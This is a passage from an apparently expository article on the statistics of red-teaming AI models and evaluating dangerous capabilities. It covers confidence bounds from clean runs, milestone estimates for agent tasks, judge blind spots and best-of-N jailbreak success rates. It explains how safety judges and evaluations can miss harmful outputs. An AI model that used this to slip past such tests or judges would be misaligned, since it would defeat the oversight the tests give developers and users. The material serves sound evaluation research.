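Such a certificate would have limits even with a tighter formula. Levy and Perl warn that random sampling can miss a small group of inputs that cause catastrophic failures. Their method also covers only random variations in the input, such as glare on a car's camera, not deliberate attacks, which are the main concern in red-teaming.

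### Stopping, patching and multiple categories

A team can watch a clean run and stop early, as long as it calculates its bound from the number of attempts it actually made and would have reported any hit. If it stops after 200 clean attempts, its upper bound on the hit rate is 1.5%. This bound is too low only if a model with a hit rate above 1.5% produced no hits in its first 200 attempts, which happens less than 5% of the time. The same reasoning applies wherever the team stops.

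The bound is invalid if the team gets a hit, resets the count to zero and continues until it has a long enough clean run. With a hit rate of 1%, it takes about 1,900 attempts on average to get 300 clean ones in a row. The team would then report a bound of 0.99% for a model that had, on average, already failed 19 times. Littlewood and Wright likewise point out that the reactor software will eventually pass, however unreliable it is, if the testers keep repeating the test.

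Testers can allow for a hit by planning a longer run. For the reactor software, Littlewood and Wright calculate that 6,636 demands with one failure support the same claim as 4,603 with none. But testers have to choose one of these plans in advance. If they plan 4,603 demands and extend the test to 6,636 only after a failure, the software gets two chances to pass. Software with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 demands would then pass 1.6% of the time instead of 1%. For dangerous-capability tests of AI agents, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires testers to recalculate the error rate for the whole procedure if they choose the counts or the pass rule after seeing responses.

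Clean attempts made before a patch should not count toward the patched model's bound. Suppose a red team gets its first hit on attempt 250, the developer patches the model, and the next 50 attempts are clean. The patched model has only those 50 clean attempts, which give a bound of 5.8%. Counting all 299 clean attempts would give a bound of 1.0%, but 249 of them tested the model before the patch, and the patch may have introduced a new failure. The 50 new attempts should also use fresh prompts, because a developer can easily fix the one prompt that failed and leave similar ones working.

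Littlewood and Wright argue that restarting the test from zero after a failure can be too lenient, because an early failure suggests that the software may be poor in other ways. The original test requires 4,602 demands without a failure. Under a rule they derive from the uniform prior, software that fails on its 1,000th demand must then pass 5,635 more without a failure. If it fails on the first demand, it must pass 6,634 more.

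The same rule requires only 2,033 further demands if the failure comes at the end of the first test, because it counts the earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter rule, based on the chance of a period of use without failures, under which every failure makes the next test longer. Both rules assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. They consider this assumption cautious when the repair works, but admit that a bad repair could make the software much worse. A red team that has patched a model should therefore, at a minimum, restart its count of clean attempts from zero.

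Testing more harm categories raises the chance that at least one bound is too low. Suppose a team makes 300 clean attempts in each of 20 categories and claims that every hit rate is below 1%. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so if the categories are independent, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 64%. To keep this chance at or below 5%, the team can divide α by 20. This is called the Bonferroni correction, and it works even when the categories are related.

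The new α is 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This equals 0.05², so its logarithm is twice as large and each category needs about twice as many attempts. Showing that every hit rate is below 1% takes 597 clean attempts per category instead of 299, or 11,940 in total. If the team makes only 300 per category, it can claim a joint bound of 2.0%. The number of attempts needed per category rises slowly as more categories are added. With 100 categories, each would need about 2.5 times as many attempts as a single category tested alone.

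Pooling the 6,000 clean attempts across 20 categories gives a 95% bound of 0.05% on the average hit rate, but one category could still have a hit rate of 1% if the other 19 had rates of zero. Adding up the separate category bounds gives too high a bound on the total risk, a weakness that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies in the rule of three. If someone makes one attempt in each category, the separate bounds add up to a 20% chance of a hit, while the pooled data give a bound of about 1%.

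### Failures too rare to test for

Because the bound falls only in proportion to 1/k, testing alone soon becomes impractical for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. That is one failure per 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies tested in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. A failure-free test would need to run three times as long to show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit.

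Fixing the bugs that testing finds doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took six experimental programs, measured how the failure rate fell as programmers removed bugs, and extended the trend to the required level. Finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Testing tends to find the most frequent failures first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A red team that patches every hit could also be left with many failures that its tests would almost never find.

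The reactor software had a much easier target, one failure in 1,000 demands, because the plant had other protection, including a simple shutdown system that used no software. Testers could also generate realistic demands on a simulator, so a test of about 5,000 demands was practical.

Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of a flight system, but an AI developer with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of a model. Bounding a hit rate at one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million clean attempts. This may be feasible for single prompts with an automated judge. If each attempt is an hour-long agent run, the attempts would take 342 years in total, or about four months with 1,000 agents in parallel. Kaur uses 100,000 attempts as an illustrative limit for a feasible benchmark. If all of them were clean, the bound would be about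 one in 33,000.

Beyond that point, most of the confidence must come from outside the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that without prior information, a program that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To expect a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, engineers would essentially have to believe the program was that reliable before they tested it. Littlewood and Strigini consider whether proofs, a good development process and experience with similar products could justify such a belief. They find that combining this evidence with a long clean test helps, but not enough to show that complex software meets the most demanding reliability targets.

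## When a hit needs several conditions at once

A failure too rare to test for directly may require several conditions at once, each common enough to measure. Multiplying their probabilities can give an estimated hit rate far lower than we could establish from a clean run of any practical length. If each of c conditions has probability W, the estimate is W^c. It is sensitive to small errors in W, and it can be wrong by orders of magnitude if the conditions are not independent.

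Each extra condition multiplies the hit rate by W, so the number of attempts needed is multiplied by about 1/W. The table shows how many attempts reduce the miss probability to 1%.

| Success fraction W | 1 condition | 3 conditions | 5 conditions | 10 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 35 | 146 | 4,714 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 574 | 14,389 | 45 million |
| 0.1 | 44 | 4,603 | 460,515 | 46 billion |

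The exponent also magnifies errors in W. Suppose testers estimate W as 0.2 when it is 0.16. With one condition, the hit rate is 20% lower than they think. With five conditions, it is 67% lower. They would then have a 22% chance of missing the failure in 14,389 attempts, instead of the 1% they expected.

### Unequal conditions

Testers who know only the average probability of the conditions will overestimate the hit rate if they use that average as W, unless all the conditions are equally likely. For example, if four of five independent conditions have probability 0.9 and the fifth has probability 0.1, the average is 0.74. Using it gives a hit rate of 0.74^5 = 0.22, but the true rate is 0.9^4 × 0.1 = 0.066. A tester using the average would calculate about a 1% chance that 19 attempts all miss, when the true chance is 28%.

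The right single value for W is the geometric mean, which is the c-th root of the product. Here it is 0.58, well below the ordinary average, because one hard condition lowers the whole product. A red team can therefore raise its hit rate most by working on the hard condition. Raising that condition from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the hit rate, while raising one of the easy conditions from 0.9 to 1 adds only 11%.

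### Dependent conditions

The probability that several conditions all hold is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, each time given that all the earlier ones hold. W^c assumes that the earlier conditions don't affect the probability of the later ones, but they can. For example, an agent can't find a flaw in a program without opening the program. If it opens the program in half of all attempts and finds a flaw in half of all attempts, the probability that it does both is 0.5, but treating the two as independent gives 0.25.

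The hit rate can be as high as the probability of the least likely condition. If five conditions each have probability 0.1, the hit rate is one in 100,000 when they are independent, but without that assumption it could be anything from zero to one in ten. Assuming independence can cause less error when the conditions are likely. Three conditions that each have probability 0.9 hold together between 70% and 90% of the time, compared with 72.9% if they are independent.

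Positive dependence often comes from a shared cause. Suppose a hit needs five conditions, and each attempt uses a new prompt. For half of the prompts, which suit the model, each condition holds with probability 0.9. For the other half, each holds with probability 0.1. Each condition therefore holds with probability 0.5 on average, which gives W^5 = 0.031. But the prompts that suit the model succeed 59% of the time and the others almost never do, so the true hit rate is 0.295. A red team that used W^c to plan for a 99% chance of at least one hit would make 146 attempts when 14 would be enough. A developer who used W^c to argue that the failure was rare would understate the hit rate by a factor of about nine.

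Some evidence suggests that AI agents follow this pattern. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 web-service tasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a record, and also measured how often each model passed the tasks separately. Multiplying the separate pass rates predicted that the models would pass 84.4% of two-task chains, and they passed 84.3%. For chains of 20, it predicted 41.4%, but the models passed 74.4%.

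Part of the gap may come from the grading. A chain's score depends only on the last task and any earlier tasks that the last one needs, so a model can pass without doing everything that the separate tests required. Wan and colleagues also think that a model that handles the early tasks in a setting tends to handle the later ones, but they don't measure how much each explanation contributes. The 74.4% pass rate leaves out two groups of tasks that included chains no model passed. Including those groups lowers it to 60.9%.

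Mistakes can cluster within a run too. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", where a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. It estimates, from a manual reading of failed agent runs, that something similar happened in about 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks could explain some of the gap, since they produce more failed edits and fewer recoveries. Whatever the cause, if errors cluster in some runs, more runs are error-free than the average success rate per step would suggest.

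Negative dependence makes hits rarer than independence would predict. For example, a disguise may get a prompt past a model's refusals but also confuse the model. If half of all prompts get past the refusals and half get a competent answer, the hit rate would be 25% if the two conditions were independent. If only a tenth of the prompts that get past the refusals also get a competent answer, the true rate is 5%.

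### Drawing without replacement

RANSAC's draws without replacement are negatively dependent too, since each good point drawn leaves one fewer for the rest of the draw. For n points of which m are good, Schönberger and colleagues replace W^c with

p = m/n × (m − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (m − c + 1)/(n − c + 1)

With 50 points, 10 of them good, and five points per draw, this is

p = 10/50 × 9/49 × 8/48 × 7/47 × 6/46 = 0.000119

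The usual formula gives a hit rate of 0.2^5 = 0.00032, which is 2.7 times the exact rate. It therefore gives 14,389 draws for a 1% chance of missing, but a run of that length misses about 18% of the time. The program would need about 38,700 draws to reach 1%. With 500 points and the same share of good ones, the exact hit rate is 0.000295, and 14,389 draws miss 1.4% of the time. The correction therefore matters mainly when there are few points and each draw uses several of them.

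Schönberger and colleagues found the same pattern with real photographs. In one experiment, the program estimated how a flat surface in one photo maps onto the same surface in another, using four matched points per draw. With only 20 matches and a 95% target, the exact formula raised the accuracy score from 2.99 to 3.31 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the average running time from 0.2 to 0.7 milliseconds. With 100 matches, the score was 10.03 either way.

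Keeping the old formula and raising the target to 99% brought the score with 20 matches up to 3.25, most of the way to the exact result. However, a stricter target also adds unnecessary draws in easy cases. The exact calculation takes only a few lines of code, but Schönberger and colleagues found it in just two of the 22 open-source projects they list. *Learning piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2026) also uses the exact probability in its version of the miss formula.

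A red team needs this correction if it builds each attempt from a short list without repeats. For example, it might combine five of 50 persuasion techniques in an attack that succeeds only if all five work on the model, when only ten of the 50 do. The correction doesn't apply if the same technique can appear twice in an attempt, or if the conditions depend on the model's own random choices, because earlier picks then don't reduce the options left for later ones.

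### The milestone method

For agents that work in stages, testers can measure the conditional probabilities directly instead of assuming independence. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a way to do this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divided a task into milestones that had to be reached in a fixed order. For each milestone, they used a human-written solution to start the agent as if it had already completed the earlier ones, then recorded how often it reached the next. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of the agent's success rate on the whole task.

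The main advantage of testing milestones separately is that the later ones get tested properly. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each, so it has a 1 in 400 chance of completing the task. In 100 complete runs, about 95 will fail at the first milestone and never test the second, and there is a 78% chance that no run will succeed. If the testers instead make 100 attempts at each milestone, they can expect about five successes at each. The resulting estimate of the completion rate has about a tenth of the variance that complete runs would give.

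Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They used ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could complete at least occasionally, so that they could compare the method's estimates with real success rates. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. They started each milestone after the first from a randomly chosen run in which the model had passed the previous one, rather than from a solution written by a person.

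The milestone method worked well when a complete run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in order. The true rate was outside the 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When any run with the right final answer counted as a success, the true rate was outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the estimate was too low each time. On a task about quantities of freon, for example, the milestone estimate was 56%, but the model got the right final answer 91% of the time.

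The estimates were too low because the model could succeed without passing through the chosen milestones, either by doing the steps in another order or by skipping one. Højmark and colleagues had picked highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method. They expect the problem to be worse for tasks like debugging a large program, where several bugs could reasonably be fixed first. Underestimating a dangerous capability is more worrying than overestimating it, because a real attacker needs only the final result.

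The clearest warning that milestone estimates can be too low comes from the task with the rarest success, which required the agent to modify a short program twice. The upper limit of the milestone estimate was 0.3%, but the agent produced the right final answer in three of 100 complete runs. If the true rate were 0.3%, three or more successes would happen only about 0.4% of the time.

Phuong and colleagues used a second method for tasks where the agent could not pass a milestone. The model proposes several next actions, ranked by how likely it is to produce them, and an expert picks the first one that would make progress. Picking the i-th action multiplies the success estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is 1/2 even for the top-ranked action, so the estimate at least halves at every step, however easy the step is.

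In one of the ten tasks tested by Højmark and colleagues, the agent only had to keep doubling a number. GPT-3.5 succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimated rate was 0.4%, or about (1/2)⁸. Across all ten tasks, the estimates had little correlation with the true rates and were always too low.

Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing from the study of rare events in other fields. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does this with adaptive multilevel splitting. A program draws many random samples, scores them by how close they come to the rare event, and discards the lowest-scoring ones. It then copies the survivors, varies the copies slightly, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survive each round, so if a tenth survive in each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million.

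*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a related technique, subset simulation, to models whose internal workings testers can't see. Both techniques set their thresholds on a score, so nobody has to specify the steps, and both continue from samples that passed the previous threshold. For this to work, the score has to rise as an attempt gets closer to a hit. If every attempt short of a hit gets a flat refusal, there may be no way to rank the attempts.

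### Reset and retained progress

The milestone method estimates the chance that one complete trial succeeds. A deployed agent might get many tries, and the overall risk then depends on what it loses when it fails. It may still have a stolen password after its next step goes wrong, but if it triggers an alarm, it may lose its access and have to start again.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out how much this matters for a task with c milestones that the agent must pass in order. The campaign has a budget of B stage attempts, each of which is one try at one milestone. Suppose each stage attempt succeeds with probability p, which is the same for every milestone.

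If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs c successes in a row. A particular run of c stage attempts all succeed with probability p^c, and there are B − c + 1 places in the campaign where such a run could end. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most (B − c + 1) × p^c, which for a large budget is about

B × p^c

If the agent keeps its progress, the successes can come anywhere in the campaign. It completes the task if at least c of the B stage attempts succeed. The number of ways to choose c attempts out of B is about B^c/c! when B is large, so the chance of completion is about

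(Bp)^c / c!

Both approximations require the result to be small, and the one for retained progress also requires Bp to be small.

Suppose a task has four milestones, each attempt at a milestone has a 1% chance of success, and the agent gets 1,000 attempts in total. If every failure erases all progress, the chance of completing the task is about 0.001%. If the agent keeps its progress, it can expect ten successes and needs only four, so the chance is about 99%. As long as the chance of completion is small, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles it if progress is lost and multiplies it by about 16 if progress is kept.

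Real tasks may lie between these extremes, with some milestones that work like save points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues divide the task into segments and assume that a failure erases only the progress made in the current one. The number of segments then determines how quickly the risk grows with the budget B. With four milestones in two equal segments, the risk grows roughly with B², compared with B if a failure erases all progress and B⁴ if it erases none.

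### Four milestones with ten clean attempts each

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published result. Phuong and colleagues had tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra on "Implement paper", a task with four milestones. Both models failed all ten unaided attempts at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation with uniform priors to put an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of success in one complete trial, and made no claim about a longer campaign.

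To find out how long a campaign the same record could support, the reanalysis sets a maximum completion risk of 1% and a confidence level of 97.5%. It considers every combination of milestone probabilities that would produce 40 clean attempts at least 2.5% of the time. Among these, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest when the four probabilities are equal, so

(1 − p)^40 = 0.025

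p = 0.0881

p^4 = 0.0000602

If every failure erases all progress, the completion risk with a budget of B stage attempts is at most (B − 3) × 0.0000602. This bound stays below 1% for B up to 169.

That limit is slightly cautious because the formula allows the four successes in a row to begin at any stage attempt, but they can begin only at the start of the campaign or straight after a failure. A computer search that calculated the risk more exactly raised the limit to 185. The limit is 166 if we count complete trials, each of which ends at the first failure or when the task is done. This is close to 169 because, at these probabilities, most trials end at the first milestone.

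If the agent keeps its progress, the same 40 clean attempts support a budget of only ten stage attempts. With a single save point after the second milestone, the paper's general bound gives a budget of 20.

The next table shows how the budget changes with the number of milestones and clean attempts, for the same 1% risk and 97.5% confidence. The figures for lost progress come from the simpler formula, without the computer search.

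| Milestones | Clean attempts at each | Budget if failure erases all progress | Budget if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Doubling the number of clean attempts roughly halves the largest plausible value of p. With four milestones, this cuts p^4 to about a sixteenth, so if failures erase progress, the number of stage attempts allowed at a given risk grows about 14- to 16-fold in the longer tests. If the agent keeps its progress, that number only about doubles. The difference is very large in long campaigns. To support a completion risk of 0.01% over a million stage attempts, testers need about 1,200 clean attempts in total if every failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if none does.

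Readers should be suspicious of the six-milestone row, which uses only 20 more clean attempts than the four-milestone row but raises the budget for lost progress from 169 to more than 222,000. A developer could make a test look much stronger by dividing the task into more milestones. The larger budget is justified only if every milestone is necessary and the agent has to pass each one separately. Experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest that this is often untrue, even for tasks chosen because they are sequential.

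### Prepared starting states

The calculation also assumes that, whatever happened earlier in the campaign, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than it was from the prepared starting state in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and state that their test does not check it. The assumption still holds if the agent adapts between attempts, provided that its chance of success never rises above the tested level.

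An average below that level isn't enough. Suppose a task has two milestones, and the agent passes both if the target runs a certain software version and neither otherwise. If 10% of targets run that version, a test that picks a new target for every attempt will measure a 10% success rate at each milestone. An agent that keeps its progress and has two stage attempts must succeed on both to complete the task. If the milestones were independent, its chance would be 10% × 10%, or 1%. The true chance is 10%, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second.

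Prepared states can also change how hard a step is. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, had the open model Qwen3-8B work through chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but in only 573 of 800 when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. In a similar test of another model, gpt-oss-20b, extending the chain from 48 to 96 steps cut the success rate on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. Further tests suggested that the longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the largest single cause.

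If milestones behave like this, an agent might do better from a short, tidy starting state than in the middle of a long task, and the test would overstate the risk. The test could also understate the risk, because an agent that reached a milestone by itself may have learned something about the target that the prepared state leaves out, or may have taken a route that makes the next step easier.

Testers can look for such differences with a positive control that sometimes completes the whole task. They can compare its success rate in full runs with the product of its milestone rates, as Højmark and colleagues did. Any run that reaches the final goal counts as a success, whatever route it takes. If the success rate is higher than the product, the milestones leave something out, and clean attempts at them can't support the budgets in the table.

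## When attempts are not independent

The formula (1 − p)^k is correct if every attempt has the same hit rate and no attempt's result is connected with another's. Red-team attempts can depart from this in two ways. If they have different hit rates, all fixed in advance, the formula slightly overstates the chance that every attempt misses. If they all share one hit rate that the testers don't know, the formula understates that chance, and the error can be very large.

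### Fixed rates and a shared unknown rate

Suppose each attempt has its own fixed hit rate, p₁ for the first, p₂ for the second and so on, with an average of p̄. The miss probability is the product of the separate miss chances. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average of the same numbers, so

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k) ≤ (1 − p̄)^k

A team that puts the average hit rate into the formula is therefore being cautious.

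Now suppose all k attempts have the same hit rate p, but p could take several values. The miss probability is the average of (1 − p)^k over those values, written E[(1 − p)^k]. Plotted against p, (1 − p)^k curves upwards, and the average of such a curve is never below its height at the average point (Jensen's inequality). So

E[(1 − p)^k] ≥ (1 − p̄)^k

For example, suppose a model has a dangerous failure, and one prompt in ten triggers it 10% of the time while the other nine never do. The average hit rate is 1%, and for 300 attempts the formula gives a miss probability of 4.9%. This is exactly right if the testers draw a new prompt at random for every attempt. If they use a fixed list of 300 prompts that includes 30 of the useful ones, the miss probability is 0.9^30, or 4.2%. But if they pick one prompt at random and send it 300 times, they have a 90% chance of having picked a useless one.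 The true miss probability is then

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9^300 = 90%

All three tests have 300 attempts and an average hit rate of 1%.

### The floor that a shared cause sets

A shared rate does the most damage when it might be zero. Suppose that, with probability b, some common cause stops every attempt in the run from registering a hit. The run is then certain to be clean. With probability 1 − b the attempts work normally, and they all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The miss probability is therefore

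Z = b + (1 − b)(1 − p)^k

The miss probability never falls below b. With p = 0.01 and b = 0.1, 300 attempts miss the failure 14% of the time, and either 3,000 or a million attempts miss it about 10% of the time. If b is 5% or more, no number of attempts can bring the miss probability below 5%.

A blind spot in the judge can keep the miss probability from falling toward zero as attempts increase. If the judge overlooks a random tenth of hits, the problem is minor, because about 11% more attempts make up for it. But if the judge always recognises most kinds of hit and never recognises one kind, and there is a 10% chance that the failure under test is of that kind, the miss probability cannot fall below 10%, even though the judge still catches 90% of hits averaged over the possible failures.

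There is evidence that judges have such blind spots. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which judges relied more on malicious-sounding language than on whether a response contained real harmful knowledge. Such a judge could mark the same dangerous answer as safe every time if the answer is written in neutral technical prose.

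Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes than when their errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide, for 1,000 items, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so 5.1% isn't an estimate of b for a judge of harmful responses, but it suggests that judges from different companies can make the same mistakes.

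Prompt templates can set a floor too. Suppose a team writes all its prompts from one template, and there is a 20% chance that the model refuses everything in that format. If the template works, each attempt has a 1% hit rate. With 300 attempts the miss probability is 24%, and it can't fall below 20%. If the team splits the 300 attempts equally among three templates, and a refusal of one format doesn't make refusal of the others more likely, the miss probability is

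(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.99^100)³ = 12%

The floor on the chance of a miss is now 0.2³, or 0.8%. Adding a second template reduces this team's chance of a miss more than any number of extra prompts from the first.

A clean run can't reveal a shared cause, because a judge that can't detect the failure produces the same record as a safe model. Software engineers have the same difficulty with failure-free tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, work out what an assessor can claim about a nuclear plant's protection system while doubting that its tests were independent. They find that assuming independence can make the assessment extremely optimistic, since software with an undesirably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated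 Tests* (2022) adds that the effect of this assumption ranges from almost none to far too large to ignore. In some of its cases, a record with no failures gives less confidence in the software than a record with some. Strongly correlated tests tend to have the same result, so a mixed record is some evidence that the tests weren't strongly correlated.

### Clustered attempts

Most test sets fall somewhere between one prompt sent 300 times and 300 unrelated prompts. They contain clusters, such as prompts from the same template or repeated responses to the same prompt. The intra-cluster correlation ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 if they always agree. With m attempts per cluster, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated hit rate by the design effect:

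1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective number of attempts is the actual number divided by the design effect. Kaur calculates that with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for clusters of 10 and 3.4 for clusters of 25. With clusters of 25, 300 attempts are equivalent to about 88 independent ones. As a cluster grows, its effective size approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.1, attempts using a single prompt are never equivalent to more than ten independent ones.

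Measured correlations are often much higher than 0.1:

- *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when AI models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. With ρ = 0.258, the design effect was 5.9, and the 2,400 answers were worth 407.
- Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two versions of the prompt. The correlation between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs.
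- *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked models to rate the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

None of these studies measured rare dangerous behaviour, so their values of ρ may not apply to a red-team test. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature, which makes repeated runs more alike.

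The design effect is a statement about variance, and putting the effective number of attempts into (1 − p)^k gives only a rough miss probability. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead. It gives each cluster its own hit rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and treats the attempts within the cluster as independent at that rate. If the average hit rate is p, and s stands for 1/ρ − 1, the chance of a hit after j misses in the same cluster is

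ps / (s + j)

With p = 0.01 and s = 10, the chance that the next attempt finds the failure starts at 1%, falls to 0.5% after ten misses and reaches 0.1% after 90, because each miss makes it more likely that the prompt is one of the useless ones. The probability that a whole cluster of m attempts misses is the product of (1 − this chance after j misses) for every j from 0 to m − 1. The probability that several independent clusters all miss is the product of their miss probabilities.

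The next table applies both methods to the earlier example, in which one prompt in ten has a 10% hit rate and the rest have a rate of zero. The correlation is 1/11, or about 0.09.

| How testers divide 300 attempts | Effective attempts | (1 − p)^k with effective attempts | Beta-binomial | True miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, once each | 300 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 30 prompts, 10 times each | 165 | 19% | 11% | 13% |
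| 10 prompts, 30 times each | 83 | 44% | 24% | 37% |
| 3 prompts, 100 times each | 30 | 74% | 48% | 73% |
| 1 prompt, 300 times | 11 | 90% | 71% | 90% |

Both methods capture the main effect, but the beta-binomial figures are too low in every clustered row. That model gives every prompt at least a tiny chance of a hit, but in the example 90% of prompts have none. So the average hit rate and ρ alone don't determine the miss probability. If testers suspect that some prompts can't work, they should add a floor to the model.

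Kaur advises reporting the usual Clopper–Pearson bound, calculated from the actual number of attempts, alongside a bound from a model of the clustering. The effective number of attempts shouldn't go into the Clopper–Pearson calculation, which assumes a whole number of real, independent trials.

Whether prompts or responses are counted matters as much as the method. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four flagged prompts out of 328. The 95% interval for the share of prompts flagged is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. One flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of the responses to it, a sign of strong clustering. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response from the card.

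### Repeats and new prompts

Repeating a prompt and adding a new one reduce different parts of the uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two for AI agents. With M tasks and m attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / m) / M

More attempts per task shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both.

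Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with simulated data for 20 tasks, each with a success rate drawn at random between 0 and 1. With 20 attempts per task, the correct standard error of the average was 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which is too small by a factor of 2.93. As they added attempts, up to 100 per task, the incorrect figure kept shrinking, while the correct one still reflected a sample of only 20 tasks. Extra attempts also can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

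Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited runs of the same problems in their programming test would narrow a model's confidence interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model.

Repeating prompts is more useful when testers want to know only about the prompts on their list, because differences between prompts then add no uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues found that the interval from pooling all runs was about twice as wide as necessary for claims about the problems tested, but about half as wide as it should have been for claims about new problems. This matches the two inequalities, since fixed differences between attempts make results less variable and a shared unknown rate makes them more variable. A red team that has sent 30 prompts 100 times each can therefore say a good deal about those 30 prompts, but less about the others that an attacker will probably use.

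### Predicting many attempts from a few

Attackers can also repeat themselves, so developers want to know what share of harmful requests would eventually succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict this with a method called SABER. It is the beta-binomial model with each harmful request as a cluster. Request by request, the hit rate follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and attempts at the same request are independent. (This α has nothing to do with the accepted miss probability, which had the same symbol in the discussion of confidence bounds.) After N attempts at every request, the share still unbroken is about

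C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. For a single request with a known hit rate, the miss probability falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Across many requests the decline is much slower, because the requests that remain unbroken are mostly the ones with very low hit rates. The smaller α is, the more such requests there are.

Feng and colleagues fitted α in 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge, and got values from 0.15 to 1.44. When α is 0.15, making ten times as many attempts still fails to break 71% of the remaining requests. When α is 1.44, it fails to break 4%.

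In the fit for GPT-4.1-mini, α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, which gives an average hit rate of 15%. The chance that ten attempts all miss is 20% if each targets a separate randomly chosen request, but 50% if they all target the same one. With 100 attempts, the first chance falls to less than one in a million, but the second falls only to 23%.

To test the predictions, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests from HarmBench. They then used SABER to predict the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts from only 100 of the results per request. To predict the share still unbroken after N attempts, the best version multiplies the share unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^α. On average it was wrong by 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed hit rate into (1 − p)^N, was wrong by 12.04 points. It wrongly assumes that a request with no hits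 in 100 attempts has a hit rate of zero and can never be broken.

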